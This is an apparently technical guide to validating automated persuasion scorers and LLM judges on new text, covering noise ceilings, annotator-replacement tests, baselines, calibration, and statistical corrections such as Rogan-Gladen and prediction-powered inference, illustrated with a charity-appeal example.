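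A better estimate comes from the correlation between one participant's ratings and the average of the others who rated the same arguments. In theory, this correlation equals √(R₁ × Rₘ), where R₁ is the reliability of a single rater and Rₘ is the reliability of the average of m other raters. The 355 participants gave about four ratings per simulated argument, so m is about three, and solving for R₁ gives values of 0.18 to 0.28. The table compares the resulting ceilings with the correlations between the trained model and people.

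| Strategy | One rater against the others | Estimated ceiling, four raters | Model against people | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 80% |
| Empirical | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 88% |
| Emotional | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 95% |
| Moral | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 93% |

Each of these percentages could easily be wrong by several points. Once the ceiling allows for disagreement among raters, the emotional score does about as well as the moral one, and the causal score has the most room to improve. The raw correlations make the model look about equally good at causal and emotional arguments and clearly better at moral ones, because they don't adjust for the fact that raters agree least about emotion.

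A user who collects only one rating per text could reject a good scorer. If single-rater reliability is 0.25, a scorer that correlates at 0.90 with the ideal ratings would correlate at only 0.45 with one rating per text, and at 0.68 with the average of four.

### Could the scorer replace a rater?

Another way to set a pass mark is to compare the scorer with an individual rater. In Ji's data, ratings from one copy of GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.51 with the other participants' ratings, compared with 0.33 for one participant's ratings. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) makes a similar comparison for labels describing how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On the hardest label, the model's agreement with an expert was 0.52, and a second expert's agreement with that expert was 0.54, so the distinction itself was hard to apply.

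Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a formal test. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining people. The model passes if it does at least as well as half of the people, with a small allowance because it is cheaper.

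This suits a small team whose members all label the same texts. Online raters usually label only a few each. For them, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version that works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled texts, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each.
2. Compute the agreement among the three labels, corrected for chance.
3. Replace one label per text with the model's and compute the agreement again.
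4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

In simulations with 100 texts, this test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

One of the 20 datasets in the study is Anthropic's persuasion data, with three ratings for each of 1,313 texts. Human agreement was 0.31, so a 10% increase in disagreement, from 0.69, would lower agreement to about 0.24. When Omar and colleagues replaced one rating with a model's, agreement fell to between 0.01 and 0.18. None of the 11 models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, passed with the default prompt.

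By contrast, GPT-4o did well in Ji's study, probably because strategies are mostly visible in the text, while the ratings in Anthropic's data also depend on the reader.

The test is meaningful only if the human raters agree with each other to some extent. Omar and colleagues recommend it when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. A model that passes is also only about as good as one typical rater, whose judgments may be unreliable.

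### Significant differences and useful ones

Ji and colleagues tested their strategy scorer outside debates by comparing the average scores of texts with and without a label. A user has to convert the difference between these averages into an AUC to judge whether it is useful.

If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the AUC can be worked out from the difference in means and the spread. Take a random labelled text with score X and a random unlabelled one with score Y. Suppose the group means are M₁ and M₀, and both groups have a standard deviation of s. Then X − Y also follows a bell curve, with a mean of M₁ − M₀ and a standard deviation of s√2, because the variances add. The AUC is the chance that X − Y is above zero:

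AUC = Φ((M₁ − M₀) ÷ (s√2)) = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here d is the standardized difference, the difference in means divided by s, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the same result and a version for groups with unequal spreads.

For the charity chats, the difference in causal scores was 0.047. With a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 0.188, and Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.133) = 0.55. The table shows the same calculation for two larger differences and a smaller standard deviation.

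| Score and label | Difference in means | AUC if s = 0.25 | AUC if s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal score, logical appeals in charity chats | 0.047 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Moral score, moral emotion in petitions | 0.225 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Causal score, slippery slopes in presidential debates | 0.409 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Both standard deviations are assumptions, because Ji and colleagues report none. They promise to release their model's outputs, and if these include the scores for the outside texts, anyone could compute the AUC directly.

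All three differences are significant at the 0.001 level, although the scorer is nearly useless for the first task and good at the third. With n texts in each group, the test statistic is d × √(n/2), which has to exceed about 3.3 for significance at that level. A d of 0.188, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.55, reaches that threshold with about 620 texts per group. A large enough sample will make almost any difference significant without raising the AUC.

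The reported significance limits how large the standard deviation could plausibly be. The charity corpus has 325 logical appeals and 3,988 other sentences, which give about the same precision as two groups of 600 sentences each. If Ji's team used all of them, a difference of 0.047 could reach the 0.001 level only if the standard deviation was about 0.25 or less. That makes 0.55 close to the worst case for this task.

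A score with an AUC of 0.55 is of little practical use. Suppose someone uses the causal score to search the charity chats for logical appeals and reads the top-scoring tenth of sentences. About 10% of those sentences would be logical appeals, compared with 7.5% in the whole corpus. With an AUC of 0.88, about 41% would be.

The formula is unreliable when scores bunch up near 0 or 1, as a classifier's often do. Suppose 6% of the logical appeals score 0.8 higher than everything else, and the rest score like other sentences. The difference in means is then 0.048, almost the same as the real difference, but the AUC is only 0.53. *Not normal*, a study of effect sizes in skewed data, also gives a way to calculate this kind of figure by counting pairs, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. A charity with its own labelled sample should use that method instead of the formula.

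### Simple baselines

A scorer's results may correlate strongly with the labels because they track a simple feature that a spreadsheet could calculate. The charity should therefore test a few simple rules on the same texts and labels.

A constant guess is the easiest baseline. Someone who answers "no" every time when asked whether a sentence in the charity chats contains a logical appeal will be right 92.5% of the time, so a scorer with 90% accuracy does worse than that guess. Desai and colleagues warn that percentage agreement can make a scorer look reliable because it doesn't correct for chance.

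Length is the next baseline, and it can explain much of a scorer's success even when the scorer does better overall. Suppose the scorer has a correlation of 0.35 with supporters' ratings, length has 0.30, and the scorer and length have 0.80 with each other. The partial correlation estimates what the scorer adds among texts of equal length:

(0.35 − 0.80 × 0.30) ÷ √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.30²)) = 0.19

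Most of the scorer's apparent skill therefore came from giving longer letters higher scores. That might not matter to a charity that wants to find good letters in an archive, but a charity that edits letters to raise their scores would mainly learn to write longer ones.

To check how much topic alone explains, the charity can predict each appeal's rating from the average of the other appeals for the same cause. It should also compute the scorer's correlation with the ratings within each cause. If supporters prefer appeals about children to appeals about roof repairs, a scorer can do well overall just by recognizing which appeals are about children, even if it can't help the charity choose between two letters about the same roof.

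The scorer has to beat the best of these rules by more than chance would explain. Because the scorer and the rules are tested on the same texts, the charity can draw repeated random samples of those texts, as in the test by Omar and colleagues, and compute the scorer's lead over that rule each time. If the lead is below zero in more than a few percent of the samples, the charity can't be confident that the scorer adds anything.

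Comparing the scorer's performance on the new sample with its performance on the source corpus shows how much it lost. The comparison should use the same measure for both, include only source texts that the scorer wasn't trained on, preferably about new topics, and account for the noise ceilings. Suppose a scorer reaches a correlation of 0.60 on debates, where ten raters per text give a ceiling of 0.90, and 0.45 on appeals, where three raters give a ceiling of 0.68. It achieves about two thirds of the possible correlation on both, so the apparent loss is due to noisier ratings.

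### Subgroups and calibration

A scorer can do well on average and still fail for some groups of texts or readers. Omar and colleagues checked for this using ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe, from raters in 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed the test when all the raters were taken together, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them failed in two more groups.

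The failures were narrow, and a model tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance. Chance has a larger effect in small groups. With 40 texts, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.03 to 0.60, so almost any two causes could appear to differ. The charity should choose two or three groups in advance, such as new and long-standing supporters, and collect enough ratings for each.

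Calibration matters if the charity plans to use a cut-off or compare average scores. To check it, the charity can put the scores and ratings on the same scale, sort the sample into five bands by score, and compare the average score with the average rating in each band. In this invented example, the scorer was well calibrated on debates.

| Score band | Average score | Average rating, debates | Average rating, appeals |
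|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Higher-scoring bands of appeals still get higher ratings, but appeals that score 0.7 have an average rating of only about 0.4. Reporting that "most of our appeals score above 0.6" would therefore be misleading.

If a prompted judge refused to score some texts, the charity should also report how many there were and what they had in common.

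### A new kind of text or a new kind of label?

The external test by Ji and colleagues changed both the texts and the label definitions, so it can't show which change caused a weaker result.

Having the same raters label both kinds of text with one guide solves this problem. Ji and colleagues did this for simulated and presidential debates, so their comparison mainly reflects how models' language differs from politicians'. They could extend the comparison by adding a few hundred sentences from the charity chats.

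The raters' guide should define each strategy without mentioning debates and give examples from both settings. Raters should see the two kinds of text in mixed order, with the same number of raters for each. Otherwise, a change in the raters' habits or in the noise ceiling could look like a change in the scorer's performance.

The table shows two possible results for the causal score. All the AUCs are invented.

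| Texts | Original labels | Common guide, first result | Common guide, second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Charity chats | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

If nearly all of the gap disappears when the definition is the same, the scorer works on charity chats and the old label was the problem. If the scorer still can't find causal arguments in the chats, the difficulty comes from the texts. With 50 causal and 50 other sentences from the charity chats, the margin of error is about 0.10, just small enough to tell these two results apart.

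Researchers can also check the old labels directly against the new ones before training a scorer. If the raters' average judgement of "causal" has an AUC of only 0.60 against the original label "logical appeal", even a scorer that matched those raters perfectly would get 0.60 in the external test.

A shared guide can't remove every difference. Raters may apply the same definition of cause and effect more loosely to a short chat message than to a debate speech. Lower agreement among raters on the chats would be one warning sign.

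It also helps to read the 20 or 30 texts on which the scorer and the raters differ most. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists three things to look for: a mistake in the human label, an answer from the model that breaks the instructions, and a nuance the model missed. It recommends revising the prompt if the model's misreadings are systematic, and keeping a log of each version of the prompt and its agreement with the human labels.

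But each revision of the prompt makes the result on those texts less trustworthy, because the user keeps whichever prompt happens to suit those texts. Someone who tries ten prompts on 100 appeals will probably find one that does well partly by luck. The charity should therefore set aside half of its labelled appeals at the start and use them only once, to test the final version.

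## Correcting the scores and limiting their use

A charity that has tested a scorer on its own letters, with mixed results, can keep the scores as they are, adapt the model to its letters, correct the averages and percentages it computes from the scores, or stop using the scorer. The right choice depends on the kind of error the test found and on what the charity wants the scores for. A scorer that ranks letters badly can still help the charity estimate an average. Percentages computed from the scores can be badly wrong even when the ranking is good.

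### Training on local labels

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media*, collected 56,958 Facebook ads from Australia's 2022 federal election. They wanted to find sentences that used persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or name-calling. They had a detector trained on news articles. A political scientist labelled 658 sentences from the ads, and the team used 493 for training and 165 for testing.

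| Model | Accuracy, trained on news | F1, trained on news | Accuracy, trained on ads | F1, trained on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet (a language model from 2019) | 59% | 0.55 | 82% | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine (a much simpler classifier) | 56% | 0.53 | 76% | 0.75 |

About 56% of the sentences used a persuasion technique, so the news-trained detector did little better than calling every sentence persuasive. Even the simple classifier, trained on fewer than 500 local labels, easily beat it.

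The study sometimes describes the better XLNet model as the news detector after fine-tuning and sometimes as a model trained directly on the ads, so it isn't clear whether training on the news articles helped. Part of the improvement may also come from a change of definition, because a model trained on local labels learns the local definition as well as the local vocabulary. The news corpus marks 23 techniques, while the political scientist concentrated on the five most common.

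The ad-trained model still made 30 errors on the 165 test sentences. It missed 10 persuasive sentences and wrongly flagged 20 neutral ones, including "Have a great day!". As a result, it labeled 62% of the test sentences as persuasive, when the true figure was 56%.

Meguellati and colleagues then applied the model to the rest of the ads without correcting for these errors. They reported that 46.4% of ads were "highly persuasive", meaning that the model flagged at least 80% of their sentences. They argue that this threshold protects against single mistakes, but the average ad had fewer than four sentences. An ad with four sentences or fewer reaches 80% only if the model flags all of them, so one missed sentence excludes it.

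Local labels don't always help this much. As Sudharsan and Pacheco added training texts from the target corpus, their models' performance levelled off. The models were predicting outcomes, which depend on the reader as well as the text. A charity can check whether more labelling is worthwhile by training on a quarter, a half and all of its training texts, and testing each version on the same held-back letters.

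### Recalibration and pooled training

Recalibration converts scores to the local scale without retraining the model. In the earlier invented example, appeals that scored 0.70 had an average rating of only 0.41. A straight line through the five bands gives:

expected rating = 0.01 + 0.59 × score

Recalibration changes a score of 0.70 to 0.42, which is about right. But it keeps the appeals in the same order, so a scorer with an AUC of 0.55 will still have an AUC of 0.55 afterwards.

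The conversion also depends on how common the strategy is. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of the texts that use a strategy and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 30% of texts use the strategy, 78% of the flagged texts use it. If only 10% of texts use it, that figure falls to 49%, even with the same classifier. A conversion based on last year's letters may therefore be wrong for this year's.

Pooled training combines the source corpus with local texts. It makes most sense when a charity has too few labelled texts to train a model on those alone, though adding more corpora has improved results only modestly in tests on unfamiliar texts. A large source corpus can outweigh the local one. If a charity added 500 letters to the 11,420 simulated debate arguments from Ji and colleagues, the letters would make up only about 4% of the training data. The charity can give each letter more weight, and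 should check that the pooled model beats one trained on the letters alone.

Neither method can repair a wrong target, such as ratings when the charity wants to predict donations. The choice of definition is a similar problem. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, such as protest and hate speech. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Rewording a definition without changing its meaning changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. (The 61% is an extreme case, because those texts lacked facts that the definitions asked about.)

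None of the six concepts was a persuasive strategy, but "evidence" has the same problem because its meaning differs between debates and loan requests. Corrections can only align the scores with the definition the human raters used, so the user has to choose one before labelling starts.

### A gap that consists entirely of errors

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether charity appeals use a certain strategy less often than debates do, and 30% of the texts in each setting actually use it. The classifier has lower sensitivity (the share of texts using the strategy that it flags) and lower specificity (the share of other texts that it leaves unflagged) on appeals than on debates.

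| Per 1,000 texts | Debates | Charity appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that use the strategy | 300 | 300 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Correctly flagged | 255 | 165 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 105 |
| Share reported by the classifier | 32.5% | 27.0% |

The classifier produces a gap of 5.5 percentage points where there is none, and scoring a million texts would only make the researcher more confident in this wrong answer.

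If the researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can recover the true share. The observed share is the sum of the correct and the wrong flags:

observed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For debates, this is (0.325 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.225 ÷ 0.75 = 0.30. For appeals, it is (0.27 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.30.

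Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. They also show that the raw figure is too high when the strategy's true share is below a certain point and too low when it is above. Misses and false alarms cancel out at that point, which is 40% for the debate error rates and 25% for the appeal error rates. If the true share is 30%, the debate figure is therefore too high and the appeal figure too low.

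The researcher needs separate error rates for each setting. Using the debate rates for the appeals would give (0.27 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or 22.7%. This would widen the false gap from 5.5 points without correction to 7.3 points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this in real data. A language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The better model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

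This happened because the grader could barely tell the better model's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.09 for that model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. It is 0 for a classifier that flags texts at the same rate whether or not they use the strategy. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each group, along with the difference between groups.

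Researchers sometimes borrow error rates they cannot check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Its labelled sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, but the study applies the same error rates to those pairs and describes this as "a plausible but untested assumption".

The error rates must also describe the same unit of text as the observed share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out this mismatch in its own example, which combines a rate per conversational turn with a sensitivity measured for patterns of defects. Meguellati's team would have the same problem if it used error rates measured on sentences to correct the share of highly persuasive ads. The formula also can't correct an observed share close to zero. With the appeal error rates, any observed share below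 15% gives a negative corrected share.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips sensitivity and specificity and measures the average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average prediction for the unlabelled texts. They then add its average error on a labelled sample, where the error is the human label minus the prediction:

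estimate = mean prediction + mean of (human label − prediction)

Suppose a charity has 6,000 appeals and people label a random sample of 200. They find the strategy in 60, or 30%. The classifier flags 33 of those 60 and wrongly flags 21 others, which makes 54, or 27%. The mean error is therefore +3 percentage points. If the classifier also flags 27% of the other 5,800 appeals, the corrected estimate is 27% plus 3 points, or 30%.

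This correction also works for scores on a continuous scale, such as the average quality of the appeals. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that, even when the human labels are yes or no, the precision of a corrected estimate depends on whether the researcher keeps the model's probabilities or only its final answers.

A later version, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the predictions' contribution by a number, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In the invented example, the best λ is about 0.7 for debates and 0.4 for appeals.

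The table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, if each setting has 6,000 texts and people label 200 of them, chosen at random.

| Method | Debates | Charity appeals |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
| Formula with sensitivity and specificity | ±6.1 | ±14.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.8 | ±6.9 |
| The same, with the best λ | ±4.4 | ±5.8 |

For the appeals, the formula more than doubles the uncertainty, so the charity would do better to ignore the classifier and count its own labels. The classifier is so poor on appeals that even the best method reduces the margin only from 6.4 points to 5.8.

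Results on real data are similar. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using language models as judges and 41 to 49 human labels for each comparison. The formula's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be of much use for estimating a percentage. With the best λ, prediction-powered intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

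By the usual calculation, however, the human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also notes that adjusting λ often helps little in practice.

The formula and prediction-powered inference rest on different assumptions. The formula requires the classifier to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled texts as on the texts of interest, but it allows the strategy to be more common in one set than in the other. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the formula stayed accurate when the strategy's true share differed between the two sets, while prediction-powered inference became biased.

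Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about the classifier's quality, but the labelled texts must be a random sample, weighted if necessary, of the texts that the estimate describes. The sample also can't include texts that the classifier was trained on, because its errors on those would be unusually small.

Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for a charity that can draw a random sample of its own letters. The formula is mainly useful when the labelled texts come from elsewhere and there is good reason to think the error rates are the same for both sets of texts. That is hard to argue when the labelled texts are debates and the charity is scoring appeals.

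### Noisy raters and trends over time

Both methods treat the human labels as correct, which is an optimistic assumption for persuasion. If all the raters make the same mistake, it carries over into the corrected estimate.

In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose a two-stage correction. A charity could have two volunteers label a random 600 of its 6,000 appeals and have an expert review about 150 of those. The expert can review a larger share of the appeals on which the volunteers disagree, as long as every labelled appeal has a known chance of selection. The charity uses the expert's decisions to correct the volunteers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier.

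In Chew and Williams's tests, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, when the ordinary labels contained useful information. The result still describes what this expert would say under these instructions, so another expert with another definition could get a different answer.

Errors can also create false relationships between variables. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, examined a classifier that detects toxic online comments with 92% accuracy. It too often mislabeled comments as toxic when people mentioned their race or ethnicity. Its labels produced a slight negative association between likes and toxicity that did not appear with human labels. The researchers warn that a classifier built in one context and used in another is likely to make systematic errors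 of this kind. Only one of the 48 studies they reviewed had corrected for misclassification.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) extends to regressions the method of correcting scores with a labelled random sample. A historian could use it to check the small trend towards emotional and moral arguments that Ji and colleagues found in presidential debates, but would need human labels from every period.

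### Matching uses to evidence

| Use | Evidence needed from the target setting | Does correcting averages help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking texts within one setting | A rank correlation or AUC on a random sample, clearly better than length or topic alone | No, the order stays the same |
| Estimating how common a strategy is | Human labels on a random sample, and an interval around the corrected estimate | Yes |
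| Comparing settings or periods | A labelled random sample from each, with the same definition and unit of text, and an interval around the difference | Yes, if each has its own labels |
| Choosing or optimising texts by score | Evidence that higher-scoring texts get more of the desired outcome, and a randomised experiment if people edit texts to raise the score | No |

If a scorer ranks letters no better than sorting them by length would, a charity that wants a ranking should drop the scorer or train a new one. The same scorer might still slightly improve an estimate of how many letters mention a child, because that estimate requires only an average.

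Comparing settings requires many labelled texts because the scorer can make different errors in each one, and the difference carries the uncertainty of both samples. In the invented example, the best method has a margin of error of ±4.4 points for debates and ±5.8 for appeals, which gives ±7.3 for the difference. The researcher could easily miss a true gap of five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 900 labelled texts from each setting, or about 1,300 without the classifier. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning such studies.

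Choosing a text by its score requires evidence that scores predict the outcome itself, such as donations. Suppose the average donation rate is 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between appeals, and a charity sends the highest-scoring of ten drafts. If scores have a correlation of 0.35 with donation rates, the chosen appeal's expected donation rate is 5.5%, compared with 6.5% if scores predicted donation rates perfectly. If the 0.35 is only a correlation with supporters' ratings, and scores are unrelated to donations, the expected rate is 5%, the same as for a draft picked at random.

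Optimising for the scores is riskier still, because it changes the texts. A scorer may have worked on old letters because the fundraisers who cited evidence also understood their donors. Someone who now adds statistics to every letter will get higher scores without gaining that understanding. The old test results no longer apply, because the new letters differ from the letters used in the test in the features that raise the score.

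The charity would have to randomly send each supporter either an original or an edited letter and compare the donations. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% in the share of recipients who donate takes about 31,000 recipients for each version. The charity can spread them over many pairs of letters, because it is testing editing by score rather than any single letter. A charity that can't reach that many people can still use a scorer with a good local ranking to find promising letters in its archive, then have a fundraiser read them and decide which to use.
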